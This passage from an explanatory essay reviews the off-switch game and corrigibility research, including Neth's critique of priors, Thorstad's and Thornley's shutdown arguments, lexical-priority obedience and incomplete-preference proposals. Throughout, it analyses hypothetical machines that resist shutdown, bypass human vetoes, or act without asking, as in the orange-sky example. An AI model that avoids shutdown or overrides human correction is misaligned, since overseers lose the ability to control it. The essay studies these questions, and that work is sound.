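Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally by his own standards. How reasonable his decision looks from the outside depends on his prior, and if the prior is strange, the decision can look terrible. The off-switch game was attractive because it is very hard to write down a reward function that captures what people want, and a machine that always deferred would spare designers from having to get it right. But once answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on his prior over Alice's preferences, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard to specify.

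*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much a prior can matter even if the human makes no mistakes. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the human knows which. They have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose she wants A and places her block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do the same half the time, so a robot that started out more than two-thirds sure of B still thinks B more likely. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain she wants B, so neither move gets her shape A.

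Their solution is for the robot to treat her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. This works for any prior that doesn't rule A out, but only in the limit where the human is perfectly rational. If she sometimes places a block by mistake, the robot's prior matters again, so their solution doesn't remove Neth's problem.

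Neth's claim that a prior is as hard to specify as a reward function seems too strong, though. A reward function has to be right, but a prior can be wrong in many ways and still leave Rob unsure enough to ask. Milli and colleagues' result about extra features suggests that designers can lean towards caution with only modest drawbacks. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's tastes from 30 error-prone choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring.

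Caution makes a machine less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of options it has. A machine may also become less cautious as it learns. Suppose a designer gives Rob the prior from −40 to 60, so that he defers even if Alice is wrong 30% of the time. If a year of bookings then convinces him that the range is really −10 to 90, he will stop deferring if she is wrong more than 1.2% of the time. That may be fine if he has learned her tastes correctly. But if his model has left something out, his confidence will be unjustified, and he will be less willing to let her correct him.

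## How much does the critique matter, and how has it been answered?

An anonymous referee asked Neth why a few failures to defer matter if machines almost always defer. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic. A powerful machine might use up a resource, permanently change what people want or, in the worst case, cause human extinction, and nobody could undo the mistake. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. Even a machine that wrongly bypasses people in only one of every 100,000 decisions will do so about every hundred days if it makes a thousand decisions a day.

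Most of these failures would probably be harmless, though, because Rob skips asking when he thinks a veto would prevent little harm. With the prior from −10 to 90, even a perfect veto saves only half a unit on average. So if Rob judges the stakes correctly, he will decide about hotels without asking Alice but ask her about anything that might be a disaster. The dangerous failures happen when he badly misjudges the stakes, and he can't identify those cases himself.

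Neth challenges defenders of assistance games to show that real machines are very likely to meet the three assumptions behind the 2017 result. They don't have to show that much. The assumptions guarantee deference, but a machine can also defer without them, as Rob does to a fallible Alice when he is unsure enough about the hotel. Defenders could instead try to show that machines will usually be unsure enough, and people reliable enough, for asking to be worthwhile. But that is still a prediction about machines nobody has built, and Neth is right that it needs an argument.

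### The dilemma

Neth sees a wider problem for Russell's aim of provably beneficial AI. Any proof that a machine will behave well has to assume something about how it decides and what it knows. Strong assumptions, like those of the 2017 theorem, allow interesting guarantees but may not hold for many machines, while weak assumptions cover more machines but guarantee little. Some assumptions in between might cover nearly every plausible machine and still guarantee something useful. Neth thinks it is unclear whether this will work, because we know little about what AI agents might look like.

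Russell's comparison with a rigid beam suggests a middle course, since engineers can work out how far a real beam may bend before the structure fails. Designers could similarly work out how often Alice can be wrong before Rob stops deferring. Rob doesn't always defer to a fallible Alice, but if he maximises expected utility and has the prior from −40 to 60, he does so as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time. Designers could in principle check whether a machine and its users meet that condition. This wouldn't satisfy Neth, because designers would still have to worry about the machine's prior.

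### Is a shutdown request a warning?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about what a request can achieve. Thorstad asks whether the difficulty of shutting machines down supports the fear that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something similarly permanent. One target is a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

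Thorstad objects that nobody has yet asked this agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but still drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives a machine credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad describes this as the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, "one standard solution to the shutdown problem". Thorstad cites Neth as pushback in a footnote but doesn't discuss Neth's arguments.

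The threshold formula for misleading answers shows how much difference this evidence can make. Suppose Rob is 99% sure that a plan would gain people 45, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it would lose them 1,000. He will then defer unless their answers are wrong more than about 18% of the time. In Neth's hotel example, where Rob was less confident but the possible loss was much smaller, the threshold was 1.2%. A no can give Rob reason to drop the plan even if he still thinks it would probably help people. If answers are wrong 10% of the time, a no raises his probability of disaster from 1% to only about 8%, but that lowers the plan's expected utility to about −42.

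If Rob instead starts out thinking the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, he defers only if answers are wrong less than about 0.2% of the time. Thorstad suggests letting people express how strongly they object, which would help here. Suppose Alice has an alarm that she would sound in 90% of real disasters and in 0.1% of other cases. An ordinary "no" that is wrong 10% of the time wouldn't stop Rob, but the alarm would, because it raises his probability of disaster to about 8%. He also has reason to leave the alarm connected, since on average it saves 0.09 and loses only 0.045 through false alarms.

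The alarm can't help if Rob gives the disaster zero probability. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. He is confident that the plan is right and isn't sure that asking would tell him what people really want, so he goes ahead without asking. Whether he would do this depends on his prior. He has a strong reason to ask if he gives even a small probability to people finding an orange sky a terrible loss. But if his prior allows for nothing worse than mild annoyance, their objections can convince him only that they are mildly annoyed.

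Thorstad argues that anyone who expects machines to ignore emphatic warnings must explain why they would be so confused about human preferences, or care so little about them. That demand seems fair in the case of extinction, since a machine with even a basic knowledge of people would know that they don't want it. The machine would still have to take seriously the possibility that its plan might cause extinction. The demand is less convincing in the case of the orange sky, because a machine could understand people well in general and still miss something its designers never thought to include.

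Thorstad also points out that a machine that cares about respecting people's preferences may object to disobeying them, whatever the consequences. The off-switch game leaves this out because Rob's payoff depends only on what happens to Alice, not on whether he asked her. It would be easy to add, for example by assuming that being bypassed itself lowers Alice's payoff by 4. Neth's confident Rob would then keep deferring until her error rate reached about 11%.

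### When the machine knows more

How much the machine learns by asking also depends on what the human knows. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, which predates Neth's paper, a perfectly rational human blocks some working code because she can't see which kind of code the machine has. If the machine could tell her, she would approve exactly the code that works, and always asking would yield an average payoff of 2 instead of 1. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is among the best policies if the human knows everything the machine knows, or if the machine can tell her all of it.

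Giving the human only some of the missing information can make the machine ask less. In a second version of the game, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the machine has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best to ask every time. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then knows that any request concerns code B, so she rejects it on version 1.0 and approves it otherwise. This raises the average payoff to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the machine always asked. Asking works as a message here, and it is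 most informative when the machine doesn't always ask.

This is a different problem from the ones Neth describes. Clearer or more honest communication wouldn't help, because the human is wrong about the facts, not about her preferences. The problem could become more serious as machines improve, since a machine that knows far more than its users may often have grounds to think they would withdraw their objections if they knew what it knows. Sometimes it will be right, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs in such a model may omit some of what the human cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise them could still be worrying.

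### What uncertainty can't do alone

Benavoli and colleagues also prove that, as their simulations suggested, a robot will defer to a human who makes random errors only if it is uncertain about that human's preferences. But uncertainty isn't sufficient, as Neth's example of the confident Rob shows.

Their finding about honest messages applies only to strategic answers, and it assumes that the human knows the robot's prior. It doesn't help when answers are wrong because of a noisy channel, self-deception or carelessness.

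Some apparent errors may come from how the machine asks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a human who judges options by several standards and can't always rank them. Suppose Alice can't say whether a quiet hotel is worth the extra money. If Rob makes her choose, she may pick the quiet hotel one day and the cheap one the next, and he will conclude that she makes mistakes. If she can instead reply that she can't compare them, and she is otherwise rational, no alternative to deferring is better by all her standards, so Rob may defer but isn't required to.

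Benavoli and colleagues also discuss criticisms of the 2017 model. One, which Neth shares, is that machines may lack the information to assign exact probabilities. They relax several standard assumptions about preferences, but their results still assume expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning, the assumptions behind Neth's argument about information aversion.

### Putting the off switch first

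Another approach is to make the machine obey shutdown commands whether or not it expects this to satisfy people's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues first consider a fixed bonus for obeying. A bonus of 100 would outweigh one hotel booking worth 45 but not three of them, so the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would avoid this, but adding 45 or 10 to infinity gives the same result, so the machine could no longer tell a good booking from a bad one. They propose giving the shutdown command lexical priority, which means the machine first compares its options by whether they obey the command and considers how well they do the task only to break ties.

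They would build this ordering in, because a machine might not learn it from people's choices. If most of its examples came from people who wanted it left on, it might learn to stay on. A machine with the right ordering would obey Alice even if it was 99% sure that she was mistaken, so its prior over her preferences would no longer matter. But designers would have to be able to install the ordering, and the machine would have to recognise the command. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error never affects the shutdown command, only the task, because the command is so simple. That assumption is reasonable if the command is given by pressing a button, but less so if it is spoken over a noisy line.

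Strict priority also works badly when probabilities are small. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier because the command is clear and people can prepare for what follows, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But a machine that always put obedience first might still refuse to fetch coffee from a noisy kitchen, where it would be slightly less likely to hear Alice tell it to stop.

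In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives a machine five separate goals: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer, and proves that in a single-round game the machine always waits for approval, even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than it does. The proof therefore doesn't need the assumptions about human reliability that Neth criticises, but it relies on strong assumptions about the machine's goals.

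The benefit of Alice's control then depends on how reliable she is. Nayebi shows that an obedient machine can still leave people worse off on average, and rules this out by assuming that the human always stops an action she has reason to expect will do harm. In Neth's hotel example, a machine that always obeys gives up 0.32 on average if Alice is wrong 2% of the time, but 7.7 if she is wrong 20% of the time. A loss of 0.32 looks well worth accepting for a dependable off switch.

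Nayebi also considers machines that learn these goals imperfectly. In a single round, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error in what the machine has learned and in how it plans. A gradual guarantee like this might soften Neth's dilemma, but it requires the learned goals to be nearly right in every possible situation, and tests can cover only some situations.

The version for many rounds is much more restrictive because it requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with the weight the machine gives to future rewards. This is possible only if the machine values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Few useful machines would discount future rewards that heavily, so the guarantee is strong but applies to very few machines. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible machine and environment, whether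 the machine will ever violate the safety conditions.

Thornley's own proposal uses incomplete preferences. As Thorstad explains it, the machine prefers one possible future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both, so it has no reason to favour a longer run over a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained software agents based on this proposal to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose roughly at random between shorter and longer games, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

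Thorstad objects that this reduces performance, because a longer run often lets a machine do more good. If a short game offered one coin and a long game offered 100, an agent that chose each half the time would collect 50.5 on average instead of 100. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins, although with two equally likely lengths it never exceeds half of what the agent could have collected.

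The proposal doesn't depend on what the machine believes about human preferences, so misleading answers and a reluctance to learn don't undermine it. But it depends on training that keeps the machine indifferent to how long it runs, even in situations unlike those it trained on. It also covers less than the off-switch game was meant to. Such a machine would have no motive to protect itself from shutdown, but its indifference wouldn't make it ask people before doing something they might object to, such as turning the sky orange.
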